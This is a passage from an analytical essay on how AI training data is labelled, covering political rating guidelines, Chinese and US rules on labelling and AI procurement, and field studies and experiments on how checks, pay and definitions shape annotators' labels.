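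A left-leaning answer is also not enough to conclude that the instructions failed. Tutors may have ignored them, or their ratings may have been too few to outweigh what the model had learned from the internet. The number of tutors would not show how many ratings followed the instructions, because, as CBS News explains, developers can give the same manual to other AI systems, which then rate answers in place of people. One page of instructions could therefore govern far more ratings than the tutors made.

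To test the guidelines' effect directly, a developer could have annotators rate the same answers under the old guidelines and again under the new ones, train one copy of a model on each set of ratings, and ask both copies the same political questions. Any consistent difference would come from the guidelines. Apple and xAI could run this test, but outsiders with only a leaked document could not. For Apple the difference might be small, at least on Trump, because its old and new guidelines set out the same behaviour for the model.

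### China's rules on labelling

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, regulate labelling directly. Under Article 8, providers who label data while developing a model must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, train their annotators, assess the quality of the labels and check samples for accuracy. The labelling rules must also comply with the rest of the Measures, including Article 4, which requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must explain their labelling rules to the authorities if they are inspected.

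The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) added detail in a national standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which it issued on 25 April 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. The standard's catalogue entry lists it as valid and "recommended", so it does not bind companies by itself. But it is also meant as a reference for outside organisations that assess the safety of labelled data, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

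The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the April 2024 draft as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). CSET had not found a public copy of the full final text when it published the translation, so the details below describe the draft and may differ in the final version.

The draft divides labelling into "functional" labelling, which teaches a model to perform tasks, and "safety" labelling, which makes its answers safer. The organiser must write separate rules for each. The safety rules must include examples of how to answer a risky prompt, and at least 30% of the labelling for fine-tuning should be safety labelling. Annotators receive training and must pass an assessment before starting work. They take further tests periodically, and the organiser suspends or withdraws the qualification of those who fall short.

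If annotators disagree about an item, a reviewer sends it to an "arbitrator", who makes the final decision and records it. No one may hold more than one role in the same task. The organiser must store safety labels in a separate database and should preferably use a labelling platform made in China.

Much of this could appear in any careful company's manual. The political content comes from the standard's definition of "safety", which CSET notes covers physical safety and disinformation, but also the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. The draft put the main risks in a binding appendix, which the final version replaces with a reference to a companion standard on the basic safety of generative AI services. CSET says the companion standard mainly addresses content the Party finds objectionable, including pornography, bullying and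 defamation as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

A company could meet the 30% figure while spending most of its safety labelling on pornography and fraud, so the figure is not a quota for political censorship. But when an answer concerns the Party, the annotator has very little room for judgement. An annotator who considers a criticism of the Party accurate and harmless would still have to label it as a risk, or might fail the next assessment.

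Chinese requesters also helped to write the final standard. The draft named three drafting organisations, all public or research bodies. The final version names dozens, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In China, then, the state sets the limits on political content, while companies that order labels have some influence over how annotators apply those limits. It is less clear how strictly anyone enforces the rules. In their note on the companion standard, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, the translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

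### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States government has no comparable rules on labelling, but it has set political conditions for the models it buys. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Federal agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the requirement to make judgements accessible by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents.

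The order does not mention labelling or annotators, but a guide that tells annotators to prefer one side's answers is an obvious way to build a judgement into a model on purpose. Read literally, the neutrality principle would cover xAI's instruction about woke ideology as well as an instruction to promote diversity. However, the order defines DEI as including "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", and it names no right-wing dogma. A vendor would therefore have good reason to expect closer scrutiny of a guide that treats systemic racism as real than of one that tells annotators to watch for wokeness.

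Apple removed "systemic racism" from its guidelines four months before Trump signed the order, so the order cannot have caused the change. But it gives companies that sell to the government a reason not to put the term back.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on 11 December 2025. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy; a summary document about the model, system or data; resources for users; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. None of these has to include the instructions that annotators received.

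An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it. OMB suggests asking about actions during training that affect how factual the outputs are, and about any training or development outside the United States, including the country and type of activity. Rating answers is part of training, so an agency could find out this way whether annotators abroad had rated a model's answers, and perhaps what they had to look for. The guidance does not require it to ask. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

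The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, revised a contract clause several times. The law firm Jenner & Block notes that the March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the principles, and that the June draft required them to ensure it without that qualification. The final clause is looser. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions accurately. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and the law firm Wiley says in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract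 Clause* that a formal rulemaking will follow.

The Pentagon has kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies model contract wording. Buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so the demands on vendors may vary considerably between contracts.

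GSA's clause also gives the government the right to test a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and to suspend the model's use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a significant change that makes outputs more biased. These provisions could influence labelling more than the disclosure rules do. A company that fears failing a test might remove from its rating guide anything an official could regard as ideological, and it would have to guess what that includes because the government chooses the factors.

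## How checks, pay and training bring annotators to the requester's view

A requester's guidelines affect a dataset only if annotators follow them. Most requesters cannot watch their annotators at work, so they rely on intermediaries to brief annotators, test them, correct their labels and stop paying those who get too much wrong. These are ordinary ways to run an outsourced job, but they also mean that an annotator who sees an item differently from the requester will often give the requester's answer anyway.

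### Three projects in Sofia and Buenos Aires

Miceli and colleagues observed this in the summer of 2019, at the firm in Sofia and at another in Buenos Aires. They held 24 interviews, most of them at these two firms and the rest with managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin. Both firms practise "impact sourcing", meaning they hire people from poor or vulnerable groups and sell their services cheaply. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 annotators on regular salaries, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. It paid them $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, which left them far below the poverty line. The Sofia firm used about 60 freelancers, who worked mostly from home for a fee per picture. Most of those interviewed were content with the pay but wanted steadier work.

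In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled photographs of damaged cars. For each picture, they chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. The Spanish client had sent step-by-step instructions with examples. Eva, the firm's founder, explained them in English, and Ali, an annotator who managed the project, translated them into Arabic for those who needed it. Ali then reviewed the pictures every day. If someone's outlines were poor or annotators' labels visibly differed, he called people into the office and worked with them for a few hours. Eva considered these "alignment meetings" essential and described their aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

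An imposed worldview is hard to find in this project. Two people can honestly disagree about where a dent ends, and a model will learn badly from data that mix both answers. But Ali did not know what the client wanted the pictures for, and Eva knew only that it had something to do with insurance. Without knowing the purpose, annotators could hardly argue that a different outline would serve it better, so they could only ask what the client wanted.

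A team in Buenos Aires had to devise its own categories to count and classify the vehicles driving into a petrol station. This was probably the same project in which annotators argued over "neutral Spanish". Six people watched an hour of video and soon lost count. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and later added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They also wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a category. Several worried about not knowing what the client expected. Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to guess "what the client would value the most".

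Miceli and colleagues treat this guessing as a sign of how far the client's authority extends, even when the client has given no orders. A simpler explanation is that a large company had given the same job to several firms and planned to sign a contract with the best, so they tried to guess what it wanted, as any bidder would. Better evidence of the client's authority comes from Elisabeth, a reviewer on the team. On an earlier project, she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She then not only obeyed but also came to believe that she "had been wrong all along".

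The third project was the face-labelling job in Sofia, with its seven ethnicities and its rule that old age begins at 65. When the researcher asked how anyone could tell a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said that everything was clear. Eva called the project one of the most "controversial" the firm had. She thought it important to raise moral questions about such work, but expected that clients would not spend time or money on them. She said that when in doubt about a label, "we usually obey everything that they say". Anna, an intern assessing the firm's social impact, had never heard any of the refugees ask a question, and she suspected that clients preferred a supplier who did not ask too many.

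When the researchers also asked what "quality" meant, people at both firms and the managers elsewhere all said, in one form or another, that it meant doing what the client expects. Under that definition, an annotator can never improve on the client's judgement. If the client's sample answers classify a Kazakh man as Chinese, an annotator produces high-quality data by labelling similar faces "Chinese". Objecting that the list has no suitable category holds up the work.

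An important weakness of the Sofia interviews is that most of the annotators spoke low to intermediate English, and in at least two interviews another interviewee translated. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that some people oversimplified their answers. "It's easy" may have been what Ali really thought of the face labels, but some of his colleagues may have given short, agreeable answers because they couldn't say more in English or didn't want to in front of someone from work.

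### Warnings, bans and lost pay

Online platforms have no one like Ali who can call annotators into the office. Miceli and Posada found that the instructions contain threats instead. According to one document, people who gave low-quality responses would "be banned and not paid". Another instructed annotators to check laser scans of road scenes for technical faults before starting, because they would earn nothing for work on a faulty scan.

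All three platforms in the study gave annotators items they had already labelled and treated a different answer as spam. They also mixed in check items whose answers the requester had set in advance. Annotators' accounts and earlier observations of Mechanical Turk suggest that the platforms also compared each person's answers with those of other annotators and assumed that the most common answer was right.

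Only some of these checks enforce the requester's view. Repeating an item penalises annotators who change their minds, even if they have learned something in the meantime. Comparing annotators with one another penalises those who depart from the majority, even if they have understood the instructions and most others have not. Check items tie annotators directly to the requester's view. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper on annotation as a way of sorting people, notes that the answers to such items often come from the requester or its in-house raters rather than from outsourced annotators.

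Annotators responded by writing guides for one another in Spanish, which translated the categories, gave extra examples and explained how to avoid a ban. Most annotators knew little English, and two of the three platforms gave instructions only in English, so many could not have done the work without the guides. But the guides also spread a single reading of the instructions. If 50 people use the same guide, their agreement on a post is much weaker evidence about the post than if they had judged it independently.

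The sanctions mattered because people had few alternatives. The Venezuelan annotators earned 15 to 60 dollars a week, about 20 on average, while the national minimum wage, by their account, was worth about one dollar a month. The platforms paid out only after a balance reached a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, and anyone banned before then lost the money. An average earner banned just short of a 12-dollar minimum would lose more than half a week's income. Olivia, who labelled images for Tasksource, had no other source of income and paid for her own insulin to treat her diabetes.

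Juan, an annotator on Workerhub, believed his accuracy was high, but he lost his account and never found out why. He did not ask in the platform's chat channel because, he said, people who asked questions there got banned too. He opened a new account with the same email address, worked for another week and lost that pay as well. A worker in this position can apply a category without finding it natural.

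Training can be just as one-sided. Tasksource put new annotators through week-long unpaid online courses called "boot camps", in which Latin American coaches explained how to interpret instructions. Cecilia recalled being told to think like a machine and not like a human. The coaches explained that a self-driving car could learn to treat a police car as an ordinary one if annotators labelled it that way. That is a good reason to label accurately, but Cecilia was also told that a resulting crash would be the annotator's fault, which overlooks the company that designs and tests the car.

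Conditions at Alamo, the firm in Buenos Aires, were milder. Annotators there had organised and won fixed salaries and benefits, and all those interviewed were satisfied with the job compared with their previous work. But a project manager said the firm preferred not to hire applicants who could find work elsewhere. The firm's website presents recruiting from poor areas as part of its mission, and the policy probably brings jobs to people who need them most, but it also produces a workforce that cannot easily afford to leave. Nati, who had lost her previous job while her mother was out of work, said she now had "a desk, a future". Someone who feels that way may follow instructions out of gratitude as much as fear.

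The two studies are not fully independent. Alamo appears to be the firm that Miceli and colleagues visited in 2019, since the wage, the period and several of the interviewees' code names match, and both papers include the same long remark by Eva. Their evidence on outsourcing firms therefore comes from roughly one body of fieldwork, and the later study adds new material from the platforms.

### Sixteen out of twenty

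Requesters usually decide who may do a job by test score. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on the identities behind crowdsourced labels, observes that requesters often select people by quality metrics rather than by their knowledge or experience. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of requesters' practices, criticises improvised qualification tasks that fail to respect workers' expertise.

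An invented example shows how strong this selection can be. A platform asks annotators to mark posts as hateful or not hateful, and hides 20 check items among them. Only people who match the requester's answer on at least 16 may continue. If an annotator matches it with probability *p* on each item, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20,

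where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items match.

| How often the annotator gives the requester's answer | Chance of passing once | Chance of passing five tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random guessing) | 0.006 | almost 0 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.0008 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.997 | 0.99 |

The test is very good at removing people who click at random, and that is a legitimate reason to use it. It also removes about three in four annotators who read every post carefully but disagree with the requester on 30% of them. These annotators are almost certain to pass if they learn to give the requester's answer 95% of the time. The score measures only how often an annotator departed from the key, so the requester cannot use it to tell careful disagreement from carelessness.

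After five rounds, nearly every remaining annotator either agreed with the requester from the start or has learned to answer as if they did. The two groups' labels look the same. Critics usually describe the second group, but the first may be larger, and nobody imposed the requester's view on its members. Instead, the test removed people who disagreed, which can still harm the data. If the disputed posts contain insults that only people from one region recognise, the test will tend to exclude people from that region, and the remaining annotators will sincerely report that the posts are harmless.

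That may or may not be a loss, depending on the answer key. If the disputed posts are threats that an annotator considers funny, the requester is right to find someone else. The probabilities are the same whether the requester's answers are right or wrong, so a high pass mark doesn't show whether those answers should prevail.

### Obvious labels and senseless ones

In the fieldwork, annotators in Sofia found the face labels obvious, while many in Latin America found American race categories senseless, but both groups applied the labels. This makes it difficult to explain annotators' use of requesters' categories as an exercise of power.

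Miceli and colleagues explain the first case by naturalisation, meaning that the annotators had come to take for granted both the categories and the client's right to choose them. Miceli and Posada explain the second by a different norm that annotators had absorbed, that the client is always right. Either explanation could be correct for its own case. Together, however, they cover every annotator who does the job, whether or not they agree, so neither case supports a theory that combines the two explanations.

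Separating compliance from naturalisation makes the theory testable. Annotators comply when they give the requester's label, and they have naturalised the category if they would sort things that way even without pay or checks. The platforms provide good evidence of compliance and, in some cases, evidence against naturalisation. Gonzalo disagreed with his requester about hate speech, Yolima disagreed with hers about showers, and both knew that they saw things differently. The Sofia interviews fit naturalisation and prior agreement equally well.

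Labels alone cannot show why annotators' answers change. Smart and colleagues discuss an experiment in which annotators were less biased against posts in Black American English once they had been shown that the posts resembled that dialect. The annotators may have understood the posts better, or they may have adjusted their answers to avoid appearing racist, and either would have changed the labels in the same direction.

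Several observations could count against the theory. If new annotators find a scheme as obvious as their colleagues do after a year, the job did not make it obvious. If annotators go back to their own categories once they have left a project and have nothing to lose, they complied without being persuaded. If a platform exempted a random half of its annotators from bans and their labels did not differ from the others', fear of losing pay would not explain why annotators follow the scheme. Neither study made any of these comparisons. Asking annotators for their own categories before they see the scheme would give each comparison a baseline.

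A defender of the theory could answer that naturalisation happens long before the job, as people learn categories of race and sex at school and from official forms. Smart and colleagues make a related point about "state categories", the ones on censuses and identity cards, which shape a society whether or not its members agree with them. This is probably true, and it may explain why Ali was so surprised by questions about his work, but it weakens the case against requesters. If annotators already held the category when they arrived, they did not get it from the client in Sofia, and better working conditions would not remove it. The charge that requesters impose their views therefore depends on the narrower claim that the work itself changes what annotators think or what they can record.

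Miceli and colleagues acknowledge their own role in the interpretation. They chose firms with clear hierarchies and vulnerable workers partly because they expected tensions over power to be more prominent there, and they made "imposition of meaning" the central concept of their analysis. They found little open conflict and, to their credit, reported this. But "imposition" is the researchers' term, which few of the annotators would have used.

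### Labelling the same texts twice

*How Annotation Trains Annotators*, by a Polish team (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The team tested whether annotators become better judges as they work. The 25 annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, five of each. They labelled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a young person, using a scheme of 20 techniques. These included flattery and "door-in-the-face", which means making an excessive request so that the next one seems modest. Each annotator labelled 30 texts in the first week and 174 or 175 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the first 30 again from scratch.

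On average, the annotators kept only 65% of the technique labels they had first given, although the total number of labels hardly changed. They kept about three quarters of their labels for flattery but only 41% of those for "liking", a vaguer category. They also worked faster, and the certainty they reported rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. But their agreement with one another barely rose, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the difference was not statistically significant.

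Practice therefore made people more confident in their labels, but it did not make them agree much more. This counts against the simplest version of the naturalisation argument, in which everyone who uses a scheme gradually comes to see the items the same way. If practice alone does not produce uniform labels, the check items, reviewers and bans probably account for much of the uniformity on commercial projects.

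Interviews with five of the annotators also support the argument. Some had begun to notice manipulation in everyday conversation, and all said they could now explain it better to others. Markiewicz and colleagues regard this as education. A follower of Bourdieu could call it naturalisation, since the annotators had started to see their own lives through a scheme that somebody else wrote. The two descriptions are compatible. Whether the change was welcome depends on how well the 20 techniques describe manipulation, and the annotators seem to have thought they describe it well.

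The study has limits as a test of either idea. Nobody relabelled the 30 texts without the practice in between, so ordinary inconsistency could explain many of the changes. All the annotators also attended training at the start and a question-and-answer session after the first round. The team reports that AI models learned slightly more from the second set of labels than from the first. In the most favourable setting, the overlap between the model's labels and the annotators' rose from 0.52 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. But this test used labels that the same annotators produced between the two rounds, so the gain may mean only that they had settled into habits.

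A platform check that counts every changed answer as spam would have heavily penalised the annotators in this study, including the psychologists, whose second answers may have been better than their first.

### Gaps in the instructions

Even strict checks leave much to the annotator's judgment, because no requester can foresee every item. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collect and label images of people. They found that workers' perspectives on identity influenced the pictures they gathered and the labels they chose. When the client's instructions did not address those perspectives, the data could include unintended social biases.

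"Positionality" is the usual term for the experiences and cultural norms that a person brings to a judgement. Arzberger (2026) argues that even judging whether a text is fair depends on positionality, although requesters routinely treat annotators as interchangeable. Suppose a requester asks annotators to label clothes "formal" or "casual" and gives a business suit and a T-shirt as examples. An annotator in Caracas who sees a liqui liqui, the high-collared suit that Venezuelan men wear to weddings, will probably choose "formal". An annotator in Manila who has never seen one may choose "casual". Neither has broken a rule, and check items showing business suits would not reveal the difference.

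Smart and colleagues argue that categories from rich Western countries reach the data through annotators elsewhere. They also worry about an "inverse WEIRD" effect. Psychologists use "WEIRD" to describe the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that most participants in their experiments come from. Annotators, by contrast, are often people outside those societies who label material from inside them and may misread it. If requesters controlled every label, such misreadings could not reach the dataset. Both worries can therefore be justified only if requesters' control is partial. Their view would prevail where instructions and checks are specific, and elsewhere annotators would rely on their own reading or guess what the requester wants.

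Engineers have their own reasons for wanting annotators to agree. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes that work on automated driving. They identified 18 recurring types of error, including disagreement between annotators. One expert asked whether a pedestrian on a scooter should count as relevant. Another pointed out that nobody can write explicit guidelines for situations they haven't thought of. Uniformity matters here because a car that learns two inconsistent rules about people on scooters is more dangerous than one that learns either rule.

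The same list of errors also includes ambiguous instructions, annotators who do not know the purpose of the work, and the lack of a way to report problems. By that standard, the process was at fault when Ali did not know what the car photographs were for and when Juan was afraid to ask a question. A platform that silences its annotators may get labels that follow its instructions, but it will not hear from the people best placed to notice when an instruction does not work.

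### Applying a rule without believing it

Annotators may share the requester's view or have it imposed on them. They may also understand the requester's rule, disagree with it and still apply it correctly because that is their job. Judges and tax inspectors do this regularly.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named two approaches to labelling, prescriptive and descriptive. In prescriptive labelling, the requester writes one belief into the guidelines and annotators apply it regardless of their own views. In descriptive labelling, the requester asks for annotators' own judgements and treats the result as a kind of survey. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, because a model trained on the moderators' private opinions would enforce those opinions instead. A researcher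 studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach inherently better.

They tested the difference on 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group had to say whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and had to say whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question with only a short definition.

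| Group | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Because people were randomly assigned to groups, the detailed guidelines very likely caused the large rise in agreement. The short definition produced no such rise. People in the third group disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinions, which suggests that they were using their own opinions too. A requester who writes two sentences about hate and expects consistent labels will therefore mostly collect annotators' personal views.

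The experiment also shows that annotators can produce near-uniform labels without changing their minds. The second group had to say whether the posts met the criteria, so its answers are not evidence of what its members thought. Any difference between the groups in how poor or dependent their members were was due to chance, so clear instructions can produce much of the conformity that critics attribute to economic pressure. The experiment did not examine why annotators on commercial platforms accept instructions they find absurd, and economic pressure may still explain that.

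Prescriptive labelling also makes disagreement among annotators useful to the requester, because any disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. The platforms that Miceli and Posada studied usually scored disagreement as an annotator's mistake. Gonzalo's complaint about the hate speech examples suggested that the guidelines were inadequate, but the platform gave him no way to tell the requester.

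Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a prescriptive requester can easily ignore minority views when it decides which belief to put in its guidelines, and that annotators will still use their own judgement where the guidelines leave gaps. They also say annotators need enough time on each item to consult the guidelines. The platforms in Latin America timed tasks and scored people on speed, which makes it harder to look up a rule and easier to rely on a first impression. Requesters that want their guidelines followed ought to pay annotators for the time spent reading them.

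The most avoidable mistake is to ask for annotators' opinions while judging them against an expected answer. One document that Miceli and Posada collected contained the line "We value your individual opinion", followed by a threat to ban people whose responses were of low quality. An annotator cannot tell from this whether to give an honest opinion or guess the expected one, and with a week's income at stake most would guess. The requester would then get neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of its rule. A requester that wants opinions can check that people are paying attention, but it has no correct opinion to score them against. If it has a correct answer in mind, it should publish the rule behind that answer and ask annotators to apply it.

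## Whether labels depend more on the annotator or on the definition

Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines can lead people with different opinions to assign almost the same labels. Many requesters give much shorter instructions, so both the annotators and the wording can affect the labels. A requester can change a dataset by hiring different people if the annotators matter more, but a more varied workforce will change little if the wording matters more, because most of the power then lies with whoever writes the definition.

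A hypothetical experiment shows how to separate the annotator's effect on labels from the definition's. Younger and older annotators label the same 1,000 posts as offensive or not. Half of each age group receive a narrow definition that covers only insults aimed at a person, and the other half receive a broad one that covers anything likely to upset a reader.

| Share of posts labelled offensive | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
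|---|---|---|
| Annotators under 30 | 20% | 40% |
| Annotators over 60 | 24% | 52% |

Averaged over both definitions, the older annotators call 38% of posts offensive and the younger ones 30%, a difference of 8 percentage points. Averaged over both age groups, annotators call 46% of posts offensive under the broad definition and 22% under the narrow one, a difference of 24 points. The definition therefore has three times the effect of age, but this ratio depends on the groups and definitions compared. If the two definitions were nearly identical, age would have the larger effect. The age gap also grows from 4 points under the narrow definition to 12 under the broad one, presumably because the broad one leaves more to the annotator's judgement.

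Most researchers collect only part of such a table. Some give everyone the same definition and compare groups of annotators, while others vary the definition and pay less attention to who the annotators are.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which annotators agree can mislead when one label is rare. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

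α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, or how often two labels for the same item differ. Dₑ is the expected disagreement, or how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two annotators judge 100 posts and agree on 80. If each called 50 posts hateful, two labels drawn at random would differ about half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60. If each called only ten posts hateful, with no post in common, they would still agree on 80, but two labels drawn at random would differ only 18% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.18 = −0.11.

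For ratings on a scale, alpha can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. Like a score on check items, alpha does not show why annotators disagree.

### Political attitudes and offensive posts

The clearest evidence that annotators' views affect their labels comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a study in which 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing. The researchers did not define "offensive" or "racist" because they wanted people's own perceptions. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard set that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial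 minorities.

The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes correlated with ratings of offensiveness. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the attitude predicted the rating perfectly, and 0 would mean that it did not help predict the rating at all.

| Annotator's attitude | Posts prejudiced against Black people | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
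| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Attachment to tradition | −0.21 | 0.25 |

Conservatives thus found the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberals did, and the swearing more offensive. The annotators' race mattered less. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. For the posts in African American English, no attitude was significantly linked to offensiveness ratings, and racist beliefs were only weakly linked (0.09) to ratings of racism.

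These are strong correlations for research of this kind, but they overstate how well anyone could predict a single label. Sap and colleagues correlated attitudes with each person's average over five posts, which evens out odd reactions to particular ones. Some of the posts were also similar to the questions about racist beliefs, so the correlation partly measures the same opinion twice. In one, the writer asked where white history month was, which someone who denies that racial inequality exists will probably consider a reasonable question.

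In a second study, which was closer to ordinary annotation, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate posts from a set of 571. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated prejudiced posts as less offensive and less racist, but the link with conservative politics was no longer significant for those posts. Conservatives did, however, rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The researchers acknowledge that a detailed definition might have reduced such differences, so their results apply mainly to requesters who ask for annotators' opinions.

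### Countries and regions

Critics of outsourced labelling worry more about national differences than about American politics. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called CREHate to measure these national differences. The researchers recruited 1,061 annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States, and showed them all the same United Nations definition of hate speech, with examples. Five people in each country labelled each of 1,580 English posts, and the researchers used the majority label as that country's label.

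The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five matched on another 25.5%. The labels from two countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

The 56.2% is low partly because a majority among five people depends heavily on which five are chosen, so five such majorities will often differ even if nationality makes no difference. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues formed random groups of five, ignoring country, and compared their majority labels. Two random groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Two countries agreed only about two percentage points less often on average, although for Singapore and South Africa the difference was seven. These gaps are too large to be chance, as Lee and colleagues stress, but most of the disagreement between two countries would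 have appeared between any two small groups. Comparing two groups from the same country would have been a cleaner test, since the random groups mixed nationalities and so contained some national differences themselves.

Singapore stood out most, but the researchers recruited annotators there through a different platform from the ones they used elsewhere. Singaporean annotators also agreed least with one another (alpha was 0.34, compared with 0.46 in the United States). Inconsistent labelling lowers agreement with everyone, so the platform may explain some of Singapore's apparent cultural distance.

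Local knowledge probably made some difference. Labels from different countries matched less often on posts the researchers collected from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa (76.2%) than on posts from an older, mostly American collection (80.5%). One Singaporean post complained that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British majorities called it hateful, but the Singaporean majority did not. Singaporeans may have understood the remark better, or the five who labelled it may have included few or no Malays. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare ethnic groups within countries.

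*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions rated 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated each comment. An earlier analysis of the same ratings, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. With the lowest rating scored as 0 and the highest as 4, the average was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the region around China.

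In Davani and colleagues' analysis, however, region accounted for 0.7% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and the individual annotator for 39.5%. Annotators who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings, while a country's average level of this concern had no significant effect. Agreement within regions was also barely higher than agreement across them. North Americans scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.11 with everyone else, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These agreement scores would probably have been higher for ordinary comments, because the researchers chose half of theirs for being likely to cause disagreement and another 40% for mentioning religion, gender or sexuality.

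Language may account for some of the regional differences. Annotators could say that they did not understand a comment, and those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. People in China are unlikely to understand English comments better than Americans do, so annotators elsewhere were probably readier to guess. Davani and colleagues could remove only the cases that annotators reported, so any guesses stayed in the data.

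This dataset also comes closest to the invented table, because a random half of the annotators received a definition of "extremely offensive", which covered profanity and strongly impolite or vulgar language meant to insult someone. Differences between regions were smaller among annotators who had the definition, but they remained. The statistic the researchers used, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it. This was a mild test, since the definition described only the top of the scale and left annotators to decide where lesser offence began.

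### Why group membership predicts so little

Groups can differ clearly on average even when knowing a person's group hardly helps predict that person's label. Suppose 1,000 annotators in each of two countries judge the same post, and 60% call it offensive in the first country and 50% in the second. A ten-point gap between groups this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

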